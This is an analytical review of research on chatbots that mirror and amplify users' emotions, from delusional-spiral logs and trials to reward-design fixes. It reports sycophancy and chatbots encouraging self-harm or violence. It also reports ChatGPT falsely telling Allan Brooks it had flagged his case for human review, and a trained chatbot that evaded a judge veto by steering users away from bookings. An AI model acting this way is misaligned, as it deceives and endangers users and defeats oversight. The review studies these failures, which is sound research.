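The largest study of whether users' own emotions change is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) searched about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025 and found 131,484 in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, company or role-play. It then excluded role-play and conversations with fewer than six messages from the user. A language model rated the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale, which was converted to run from −1 to +1.

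In coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations, users' messages were on average slightly more positive at the end. This average could hide a group of users who got much worse, so Anthropic also looked at how the changes were distributed. *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a single peak centred near zero, with no change as the most common result and large changes in either direction uncommon.

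This is evidence against the idea that emotional conversations with Claude routinely become more and more negative, but it is weaker evidence that Claude made people feel better. Anthropic acknowledges that people tend to describe a problem first and then discuss what to do about it, so their language would become more neutral even if the replies had no effect. People who start a conversation at an unusually bad moment will also, on average, feel somewhat better an hour later.

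Another problem is that the model was instructed to ignore the subject of a message and rate only the emotion expressed. The instructions gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. The measure can therefore detect growing gloom or anger, but it counts growing excitement as improvement, even when a user is becoming elated about a worthless investment.

The study also can't rule out rare harm. If one conversation in a hundred ended a full point lower and the rest ended 0.05 higher, the average would still rise by about 0.04, with only a thin left tail in the distribution. The study doesn't follow people over time either, since the sample contains barely more than one conversation per user.

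Anthropic did not score the tone of Claude's replies, so we can't tell whether Claude mirrored its users. It did find that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of these supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Anthropic was studying its own product, which it had trained to discourage romantic role-play. People who use an app built for companionship may have quite different conversations.

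### Logs from people who spiralled

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. They excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can show what delusional spirals look like but not how common they are. A language model labelled each message with any of 28 codes, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings.

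More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, a broad category that includes simply summarising what the user had said. But 37.5% of messages also attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. A typical reply rephrased the user's thought, praised it and then extended it to something larger. Under the definitions used here, such a reply both endorses the thought and amplifies a pleasant emotion, which in these logs was often excitement about a discovery.

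The chatbot also reciprocated affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, it was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Rewarding continued conversation would therefore have rewarded romance in these logs, even if the romance did not cause the extra length, since users who were already attached to the chatbot might both express love and talk for longer.

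The chatbots responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts. The researchers checked by hand every message in which a user seemed to express such thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Acknowledging the pain is a form of matching that clinicians often recommend, so the main failure was that the chatbots often didn't also discourage self-harm or point to help.

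The chatbots did worse when users were angry at other people. They discouraged violence in response to only 16.7% of 82 confirmed messages about it. The paper reports the share in which the chatbot encouraged violence as 17% in one place and 33.3% in another, so the true figure is unclear, but even the lower one is alarming. In an extreme case of amplification, a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. It suggested trying to bring her back first, and said that if he still wanted to "burn them" he should do it with her at his side, "as retribution incarnate".

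Moore and colleagues recorded which beliefs and feelings users expressed, but not whether those feelings grew stronger from turn to turn. Mehta and colleagues, whose feedback model used data from the same project, likewise tracked whether messages endorsed a delusion, but not how distressed or excited users were. The logs show that chatbots can keep talking with a person far into a crisis, encouraging them at most steps, but they provide much less evidence about how the person would have felt without the chatbot.

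### A million words with Allan Brooks

One of these spirals, that of Allan Brooks, is unusually well documented. ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula with limitless potential, according to Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note in their summary of the case that he was 47, had no psychiatric history, and had begun by using ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments. The episode lasted about three weeks in May 2025.

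Brooks gave the transcript to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who described it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The transcript is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Over those weeks, ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. It also treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

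Brooks repeatedly questioned whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, by the count of Jutla and colleagues. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues described earlier, a margin of twelve confirmations was enough to raise a rational but trusting user's confidence from 50% to 99%. Each time Brooks asked, he was in effect seeking another independent opinion, but ChatGPT repeated the one it had already given.

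Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had built with MIT to detect unhealthy patterns of use. Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. The figures come from a sample of 200 messages, a tiny part of the transcript. They measure endorsement and flattery more than emotional tone, though being told repeatedly that one is saving the world also has an emotional effect.

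When Brooks finally realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it had done so and that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which at one point advised him to give a thumbs-down to incorrect or otherwise problematic replies.

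If Brooks had rated the replies throughout, he would presumably have approved of many that misled him, and a few thumbs-down ratings at the end would have done little to offset his approval.

However, the case is poor evidence about any particular reward. OpenAI began withdrawing the April update, which used a reward based on thumbs-up votes, before May, so that version can't explain most of what happened to Brooks. Other versions of GPT-4o may also have learned from user signals, but the length of the conversation is another plausible cause. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) cites Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, as saying that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that what they are saying has become absurd and correcting course.

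### What trials with volunteers have measured

Randomised trials could show whether a chatbot changes its users' emotions, but the largest one did not vary whether the replies matched the user's emotion. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks with text, a neutral voice mode or an expressive voice mode, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

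Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to lower their dependence. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show how four weeks of use compares with none.

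In a companion study, Phang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The trial could miss effects limited to so few users. If one user in a thousand reacted very badly to a chatbot, a trial of 981 people would be expected to include only about one of them, and that person would barely change the averages.

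A smaller experiment, *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), tested whether the emotion in a conversation with a chatbot carries over into the rest of life. Participants were randomly assigned to praise GPT-4o, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while using it to draft a company's public statement and to get advice on an ethical dilemma. They then wrote an email, without help, to a subordinate who had forgotten an important test. People who had blamed the chatbot wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, and their emails expressed more negative emotion, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

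The experimenters chose the users' tone, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot's replies make anyone hostile. It does suggest that complaining to a chatbot could affect how someone speaks to other people afterwards, whatever the chatbot says. The reported differences were between blame and praise, so they may be due as much to praise making people kinder as to blame making them harsher. Bernays and colleagues measured the wording of 151 emails, not the writers' feelings.

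The goodbye experiments by De Freitas and colleagues come closer to what is needed, but they covered only a single moment at the end of a chat that involved no distress.

### Users with an appetite for risk

Escalation may be most dangerous when the emotion is pleasant. A person at the start of a manic episode may be full of energy, sleep little and plan to spend her savings, and a chatbot would match her delight. The companion chatbots in the Reddit screenshots followed joy about three times as closely as anger. If other chatbots are similar, they may be more likely to mirror a user's euphoria than her rage.

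For spending, gambling and stopping medication, the evidence about real users consists of case reports. These can establish that something happened, but not how often or whether the chatbot caused it. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues reviewed 17 cases of psychosis linked to chatbots, all drawn from news articles from April to June 2025. Some of these people believed they were on a messianic mission, and some had moved from harmless practical use to an all-consuming fixation (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Journalists tend to write about the most dramatic cases, so gradual escalation may be more typical of news stories than of users.

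The donated logs include a few more cases of grand plans. One participant discussed the drug DMT and supposed discoveries in physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as its prophet. Brooks's weapons and his warnings to government agencies are further examples. In each case the person took, or came close to taking, an unusual step with the chatbot's approval, and we know about it because it went wrong.

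The only experiments that measured risk-taking directly are simulations such as the one by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot trained on approval persuaded artificial users to gamble. A laboratory could inexpensively learn more by assigning people to discuss a plan they are keen on with either an excited or a calm chatbot, then offering them a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a coin toss for $20. This would show whether matching people's excitement changes a decision with real money at stake, though it would not reproduce mania.

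### Scripted conversations with newer models

Researchers can't ethically lead real people into a crisis, so they test chatbots on scripted or simulated users. In Spiral-Bench, an early example by the independent researcher Sam Paech, a language model plays an impressionable user in 30 conversations of 20 turns. In 2025, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored over 86 points for safety, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder.

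Another team sent chatbots subtly delusional messages, the last of which said the user was going to a tall building to share their message with the world. Google's Gemini responded by wishing the user "profound clarity, inspiration, and an unobstructed heart and mind", according to McGill University. The reply is serene, so a test for heated language alone would not have flagged it.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues adapted Spiral-Bench, ran 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and had human graders score every reply. Their "escalation" category, which covers replies that raise the emotional tone or the stakes of the story, is the closest of these measures to amplification. In the ordinary chat app, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, counting escalation, sycophancy, reinforcement of delusions and bad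 advice together.

How the team accessed the model mattered nearly as much. ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, the interface for software developers, as it did in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better. When the team retested the same API model two months later, the result had reversed. Most researchers test through the API, so published scores may not reflect how the chatbot behaves in the app.

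*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic test, replays real conversations. It uses 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. After each user message, a newer model received the conversation so far and wrote the next reply. A language model then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours. The table shows how often replies in three sets did so.

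| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62% | 36% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Romantic or close personal bond | 67% | 36% | 11% |
| Facilitating harm | 12% | 7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but it did much better when asked again (second column) because the researchers had deliberately picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. Any model would look good compared with those originals. The fair comparison is between the second and third columns, which still shows a large improvement.

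Other companies' models varied widely. Delusional content appeared in 64% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from a version of Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond in 27% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Models that were newer, larger or stronger at reasoning did not reliably do better in this test. Developers have since released newer models.

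When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the prompt, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The effect on sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero, so the models seem to have lost some caution rather than just become more flattering.

These tests have the same gap as the logs, because no real user reads the replies. In *DelusionEval* the user's next message always comes from the original transcript, whatever the new model replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also used a fixed script, sending fifteen models the same 30 messages from an increasingly psychotic user. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation at the last message, but a scripted test can't show how that would affect a real person.

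### Other explanations for mirroring

Even a perfect record of a user's and a chatbot's messages becoming angrier would not show that a user-satisfaction reward caused the escalation, because at least four other causes could produce the same record.

| Explanation | How it could produce escalation | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | People often answer anger with anger | The same model before and after it is trained to be a chatbot |
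| Instructions | An app tells the chatbot to play a devoted friend | The same model with different instructions |
| Memory and consistency | The chatbot keeps to the tone of its earlier replies | The same message after a short, long or edited history |
| Who keeps chatting | Calmer users leave sooner | Random assignment, with follow-up of people who quit |

There is some evidence for each of these explanations. The gap between ChatGPT in the app and through the API may come from hidden instructions or filters, since the underlying models were meant to be the same. The effect of longer histories in *DelusionEval* suggests that memory plays a part. The results of Mehta and colleagues suggest this too. They estimate that the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages typically tripled the odds of another one, while the user's raised them by about a quarter. A chatbot could have learned from ordinary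 text to stay consistent with its earlier messages, without any user rewarding it.

Conversations can appear to become much more distressed just because very upset people keep chatting for longer. Suppose 80 mildly upset people, at −2 on the scale of affect, each send five messages and leave, while 20 very upset people, at −4, each send twenty. The average tone is −2.4 for the first five messages and −4 for the rest, although nobody's mood has changed. Comparing each person's first and last messages, as Anthropic did, avoids this particular mistake.

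A chatbot can also express increasing distress when the user expresses none. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models puzzles that had no solution and rejected every answer, sometimes with a reply as bland as "No, that's not right. Try again." Over eight turns, the average frustration in Gemma 27B's replies rose from 1.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale. More than 70% of these conversations reached a high level of negative emotion, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

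Gemma can't have been copying the user's tone, because the user's wording stayed neutral. If the user had been a real person who was also getting frustrated, both would have sounded increasingly upset, and researchers studying the logs might have called it mirroring, even though the cause was their shared failure to solve the puzzle.

Soligo and colleagues then tested where the behaviour came from. They had several models continue the openings of frustrated replies, using versions from before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The raw versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar amounts of distress, as one would expect if they had all learned it from human writing. Chatbot training raised Gemma's distress and lowered that of the other two. When the opening was neutral, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2%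 for raw Gemma and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo.

This rules out imitation of human text as the whole explanation for Gemma. It doesn't show that user signals are responsible, because the comparison treats the many stages of chatbot training as one. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would need the comparison described earlier, between two versions of a model that differ only in whether user signals count toward the reward. Both versions would need to answer the same messages, with the same instructions and no earlier history, so that only the reward could explain a difference in their slopes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) already uses simulated users whose distress follows three different paths, so much of the material for this test exists.

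In the last step, volunteers with an everyday grievance or an exciting plan would talk to one of the two versions, chosen at random. They would report their mood before the conversation, just after it and a week later, even if they quit halfway. About 400 people per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in anger. If the version trained on user signals had a steeper slope and left people angrier, the reward would have caused both. If it had a steeper slope but its users felt no different from the other group, the training would have taught mirroring without causing the emotional harm people fear.

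## Tests of countermeasures in reward design

Developers can change a reward in several ways to stop it favouring replies that intensify emotions or endorse a one-sided story. The most promising result came from asking people for feedback after they had seen where the advice led, although the experiment was about shopping. Some fixes that look more direct have drawbacks. A chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation when a judge model removed harmful conversations, and a reward for improving the user's mood can favour comforting falsehoods.

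The table shows which remedies researchers have tried on real people. None of these tests measured whether users' own emotions escalated.

| Remedy | Most relevant test | Real people? |
|---|---|---|
| Give user signals less weight | Live comparison of two weights at Meta | Yes |
| Require minimum helpfulness and safety | Public safety data, without user signals | No |
| Filter the training data | Training on simulated users' votes | No |
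| Ask for feedback after the consequences | Shopping advice | Yes, 200 people, but simulated customers supplied the training feedback |
| Reward improvement in mood | Training on simulated users' emotions | No |
| Grade soothing, reframing and endorsement separately | Training with related rubrics and simulated users | No |
| Penalise changes in the user | Simulated recommender system | No |
| Use signals only as alarms | Predictions for ten earlier versions at Meta | Yes, their recorded reactions |

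### Less weight, or a minimum standard

The simplest remedy is to give user signals less weight in the reward. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the chatbot trained with the lower weight lost less helpfulness than the one trained with the higher weight and avoided its strings of repeated goodbyes, but it was no safer. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights and comparing the results effectively limited over-training on hearts.

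A lower weight on votes slows the drift toward mood-matching but does not stop it. In the earlier example, the chatbot matched distressed users' moods in 20% of its replies, and training with a weight of 0.3 on votes raised the share to 31%. A weight of 0.1 would raise it to only 23%, but four rounds of training at that weight, each starting from the previous version, would raise it to 36%.

A stricter approach is to pursue approval only while other scores stay above a minimum. Let *u* be a reply's predicted approval, *h* its helpfulness and *s* its safety, and let E[ ] mean the average over all prompts and replies. *D* measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point, and β is the weight on that drift. A weighted sum and a constraint then look like this:

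Weighted sum: maximise *w*₁·E[*u*] + *w*₂·E[*h*] + *w*₃·E[*s*] − β·*D*

Constraint: maximise E[*u*] − β·*D*, subject to E[*h*] ≥ *H* and E[*s*] ≥ *S*

If a reward is a weighted sum of approval and helpfulness, enough approval can make up for any loss of helpfulness. Suppose one version of a chatbot scores 0.9 for approval and 0.4 for helpfulness, while another scores 0.6 and 0.7. With weights of 0.6 for approval and 0.4 for helpfulness, the first version wins by 0.70 to 0.64. A minimum helpfulness score of 0.6 would rule out the first version regardless of its approval score.

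Han and colleagues suggested but did not test a constraint of this kind for hearts. They expect a helpfulness score would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and rule out a series of goodbyes when she isn't.

Researchers already use constraints to limit harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, a method in which one model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and training maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a cap. The formula in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines weights for some objectives with minimum scores for others. Developers often enforce a minimum through Lagrangian relaxation, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes as a popular approach. This makes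 a constraint much like a weighted sum whose weights adjust during training. If helpfulness has a minimum, training raises the weight on helpfulness while its score is too low and lowers that weight once the score recovers.

Someone still has to choose the minimum score. In an experiment with about 74,000 training examples, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) required the trained model to close 70% of the gap between the original model's average helpfulness score and the best score available from the candidate replies. If the original scored 1.0 and the best replies scored 2.0, the minimum would be 1.7. This target is convenient for training, but the paper points out that it is not "an externally calibrated welfare floor", so a developer can't use it to judge whether a grieving user would be all right.

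An average can also hide harm to a few people. The constraint in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) holds on average, not for each reply, because enforcing it on the worst possible reply would make training brittle. A chatbot that scored 0.75 for helpfulness with 95% of users and 0.2 with the 5% who are in distress would average about 0.72 and pass a minimum of 0.7. A separate minimum for conversations with distressed users would catch this if the developer could recognise those conversations.

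Even then, a helpfulness score may not detect endorsement. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the friend persona endorsed users' accounts more often than the default did, and readers rated it slightly more helpful. A minimum based on such ratings would not exclude that persona.

### Filtering the training data

Another option is to remove misleading examples from the reward model's training data. Han and colleagues noticed that people rarely put a heart on a refusal, so their reward model learned to give low scores to refusals, including justified ones. They tried to remove such examples with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

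Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards on the chatbots they trained with simulated votes. The first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the chatbots' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

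The likely reason is that the two kinds of data concern different situations. A chatbot can learn from general safety data not to help a stranger build a weapon and still learn from a gameable user's votes to approve of that user's gambling.

The second safeguard was a veto. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and threw out those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

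- a general question about whether the behaviour was harmful
- the same judgment with a set of written principles to apply
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general question again, but keeping the vetoed replies as examples of what not to do

Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, and were more effective than adding safety data. No version was best in every case, and using the finer harm score and the negative examples together did not give the sum of their separate benefits.

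In the booking environment, the veto made the chatbot's behaviour harder to detect. It stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, because the judge recognised the lie. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would soon have discovered the lie, but they might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to avoid a bad rating.

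Williams and colleagues had expected the vetoes to work better and investigated why they didn't. With booking and risky advice, the judge missed many of the harmful conversations. With therapy-talk and politics, it caught most of them, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the judge had accepted. Each accepted reply leaned slightly towards what the user wanted to hear, and training took that tendency further.

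This is a problem for a filter aimed at emotional conversations, because many of the replies that amplify emotion are borderline. A judge would veto "You should make her pay for this" but would probably accept "It does sound as though your family doesn't value you." If users prefer the second reply to a more careful one, the filtered dataset still contains that preference. One way to detect this would be to read a sample of the conversations that pass the filter, especially those with distressed users.

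### Asking after the consequences

Votes favour advice that looks good at the time, so a developer could wait to collect them until users know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate feedback depends on the user's forecast of the future, which the chatbot can distort. Immediate feedback therefore rewards a chatbot for giving someone false hope.

In one experiment, researchers trained small Llama models as chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the three items on offer only by asking the chatbot. A larger Llama model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations, and its choices became the training data. In the immediate-feedback version, the larger model chose right after the chat. In the hindsight version, it chose after a simulation had determined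 what the shopper would buy and whether the item met the requirement.

The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. The chatbot may still persuade her to buy a television by claiming that it has 8K resolution, but she then discovers that it doesn't, and the chatbot loses the reward. Errors in the simulation matter less than one might expect, because the chatbot can't influence them by what it tells her.

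Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with either the chatbot trained on immediate feedback or the one trained on hindsight feedback. Shoppers scored −1 if their purchase did not meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the purchase was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one earned the maximum score of 1.

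| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at the end of the chat, so an A/B test that compared votes at that point would not have favored the honest one. Once shoppers knew what they had bought, their satisfaction with the two chatbots differed by more than a point out of five.

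The experiment used ten scenarios with simple facts and prewritten chatbot answers. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody can look up whether a sister forgot a birthday out of contempt. A model simulating the aftermath of an angry message would have only the user's side of the story. If its simulations tended to end with the sister apologising, training would reward angry messages, and the chatbot could earn that reward without distorting anything.

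Hindsight should therefore work best for impulsive actions with visible results, such as gambling, quitting a job or sending a message at midnight, but it is less suited to beliefs. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before giving their second rating. Similarly, a user who comes to believe that her family despises her, and does nothing about it, may never see anything that changes her mind about the conversation. Anthropic's data on Claude fit this concern: votes stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief.

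Developers could also ask real users a few days later whether a conversation had helped and whether they regretted anything they did because of it. This requires no simulation, but a company would need about 8,000 answers for each version of the chatbot to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 5% to 6%. People who feel betrayed may also ignore the survey, and people whose beliefs the chatbot has changed will judge it by their new beliefs.

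Retention can't replace such a question. It records whether someone came back but not why, and a person whose problem is solved may have no reason to return. It is also hard to train on. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, and those that don't depend on particular replies, are much harder for a reward model to predict than hearts. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is another reason to doubt retention, since users reportedly kept coming back to the sycophantic version.

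### Rewarding the user's change in mood

If the worry is that users leave a conversation angrier or sadder, a developer could make their emotional state part of the reward. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, tried this at Tencent with a simulated user. The user has a personality, a problem, an openly stated goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, a language model works out how the user feels, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the next message. The conversation ends when the user reaches her emotional goal, when the score drops to 0, or after ten turns. The reward is

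*R* = *e*_T / 100

where *e*_T is the emotion score at the end. Unlike a vote on a single reply, this reward gives no credit for a conversation that stays pleasant for a while but finally leaves the user miserable. It also gives no credit for length.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. The training taught the chatbot to soothe users, as measured by the matching test. Its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the most successful run, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics and coding skills barely changed.

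But the same kind of simulated user supplied both the reward and the test score, so part of the gain may come from learning what this simulation scores highly. A chatbot trained with a stricter simulated user, which hid more of its feelings and accepted fewer of the chatbot's approaches, scored 66.4 on the ordinary test, compared with 79.2 for the one trained with the ordinary user. It did worse even when the test used the stricter user. A version that replied without first writing out its reasoning scored only 19.8. Wang and colleagues think harsh users give a weak model too little to learn from.

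The evidence on what the chatbot learned is also mixed. The chatbot learned to use much more praise and "deep empathy", while advice and analysis of the problem remained rare. Wang and colleagues read this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. However, their category of deep empathy includes statements that agree with the user's view, which count as endorsement in this report. They published no separate figures for these statements, so the increase could include both careful understanding and taking sides.

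Rewarding a chatbot for the user's final mood can train it to avoid bad news. In an invented example, a user asks whether a lump could be serious. An honest reply that urges her to see a doctor leaves her mood at 60, while a falsely reassuring one leaves it at 80. If 10% of the chatbot's drafts are falsely reassuring, training with the earlier formula (β = 0.25) raises their share to about 20%. The simulated user never learns what the lump was. The example of Alice and her vegetables from Carroll and colleagues raises the same difficulty.

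Other researchers follow mood over the whole conversation instead of looking only at the end. Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, built a test called ETrajEval in which GPT-4o plays a user for about 40 turns. Some conversations include fresh setbacks, such as a family gathering at which a user who regrets past choices meets more successful relatives. A classifier scores the user's mood at every turn, and the test combines the scores into three measures:

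- the average mood
- the advantage of upward over downward moves, with extra credit for large moves and for lifting someone out of a very low mood
- the average mood before and after each exchange, which shows how far a typical reply moves the user

The second measure adds up, over every pair of a lower mood *i* and a higher mood *j*,

*w*(*i*) × (*j* − *i*) × [P(*i* → *j*) − P(*j* → *i*)]

where P is the probability of moving from one mood to the other in a single exchange and *w*(*i*) is larger for lower moods. If a user moves up from "low" to "neutral" 30% of the time and back down 10% of the time, the bracket is 0.2. A chatbot that cheers people up only for them to sink again earns little.

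ChatGPT-4o-Latest came second of 18 models in English on both average mood and upward moves, just behind Kimi K2. It belongs to the GPT-4o family, and OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy. Tan and colleagues don't establish whether the version they tested was sycophantic, and GPT-4o may have responded more favorably to its own replies. Sycophancy would not have lowered the model's score on any of the three measures, because they record how the user feels, not whether the chatbot told the truth.

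Diverting the user's attention improved mood fastest in both English and Chinese. Changing the subject may help someone who keeps going over the same insult by interrupting co-rumination, but it would also let someone with unpaid bills go on ignoring them. A measure of mood trajectory could be useful as a warning when moods get worse, but as a reward to maximise it needs a second measure that protects honesty.

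A user's needs may also change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents CARE, a model that writes new scoring criteria for each turn. It might give most weight to comfort at first and more to practical help later. Adding CARE to Wang and colleagues' method raised scores on three tests of emotional support, according to three judge models. The paper warns that an adaptive reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

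### Grading comfort apart from agreement

Most of these rewards combine qualities that a developer would want to treat differently. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve people's well-being, describes sycophancy as a failure to separate reassurance from endorsement. It cites people in delusional spirals who said they were frightened or unsure. Their chatbots kept confirming the frightening interpretation when they could have offered an ordinary explanation.

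The three-part measure from Chi and colleagues suggests a reward that keeps them separate:

reward = soothing + reframing − λ × unsupported endorsement

The weight λ has to be large enough to cancel whatever users' approval adds for endorsement. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a user's false belief. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by *M*₁/*M*₀, where *M*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) over agreeing replies and *M*₀ is the same average over the others. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing reply divides those odds by exp(λ/β). The two effects cancel when

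λ = β × ln(*M*₁/*M*₀)

If the result is negative, training already reduces agreement and no penalty is needed. When agreeing replies all score 0.5 above the rest, λ is 0.5. In the earlier example, where one matching reply in ten scored very highly and the other matching replies scored zero, λ is 0.26 at β = 0.25, even though matching replies scored lower on average. Among trained chatbots no more sycophantic than the original, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it preserves as much as possible of the training's other effects.

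The penalty also keeps agreement at its original rate instead of reducing it. A chatbot that was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships before training would still be sycophantic in a quarter of them afterwards. The derivation assumes ideal training. Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N sampling less sycophantic.

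A penalty on endorsement depends on a judge that can recognise it. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's drafts endorse the user's account, that endorsement earns an extra 0.5 in approval, and that the judge catches 60% of such drafts, as readers did in the study by Chi and colleagues. With β = 0.25 and no penalty, training raises the share of endorsing replies to 65%. A penalty heavy enough to eliminate everything the judge catches would still leave the share at 42%. The judge would miss all of these remaining endorsements, so the developer's dashboard would show none. Shapira and colleagues warn of this danger, noting that chatbots often convey agreement through selective framing, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality.

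Clinically trained annotators might judge endorsement better than ordinary readers, but they also disagreed about it fairly often. A developer could have several of them label the hardest cases, train a judge model on their labels, and check it against new replies after each round of training. Checks on old replies would miss any new phrasing the chatbot had learned.

It is easier to measure emotional similarity, so a developer might be tempted to penalise that instead. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes the reward

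*R* = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

where a sentiment model compares the emotion in the reply with the emotion in the user's message. Nothing happens below a similarity of 0.3, so the chatbot has no reason to become hostile or to contradict the user's mood. The paper offers these values as a theoretical baseline, and they look too small to matter much. Similarity can't exceed 1, so the largest possible penalty is 0.07. In the example where training raised mood-matching to 65%, this would bring it down only to about 58%.

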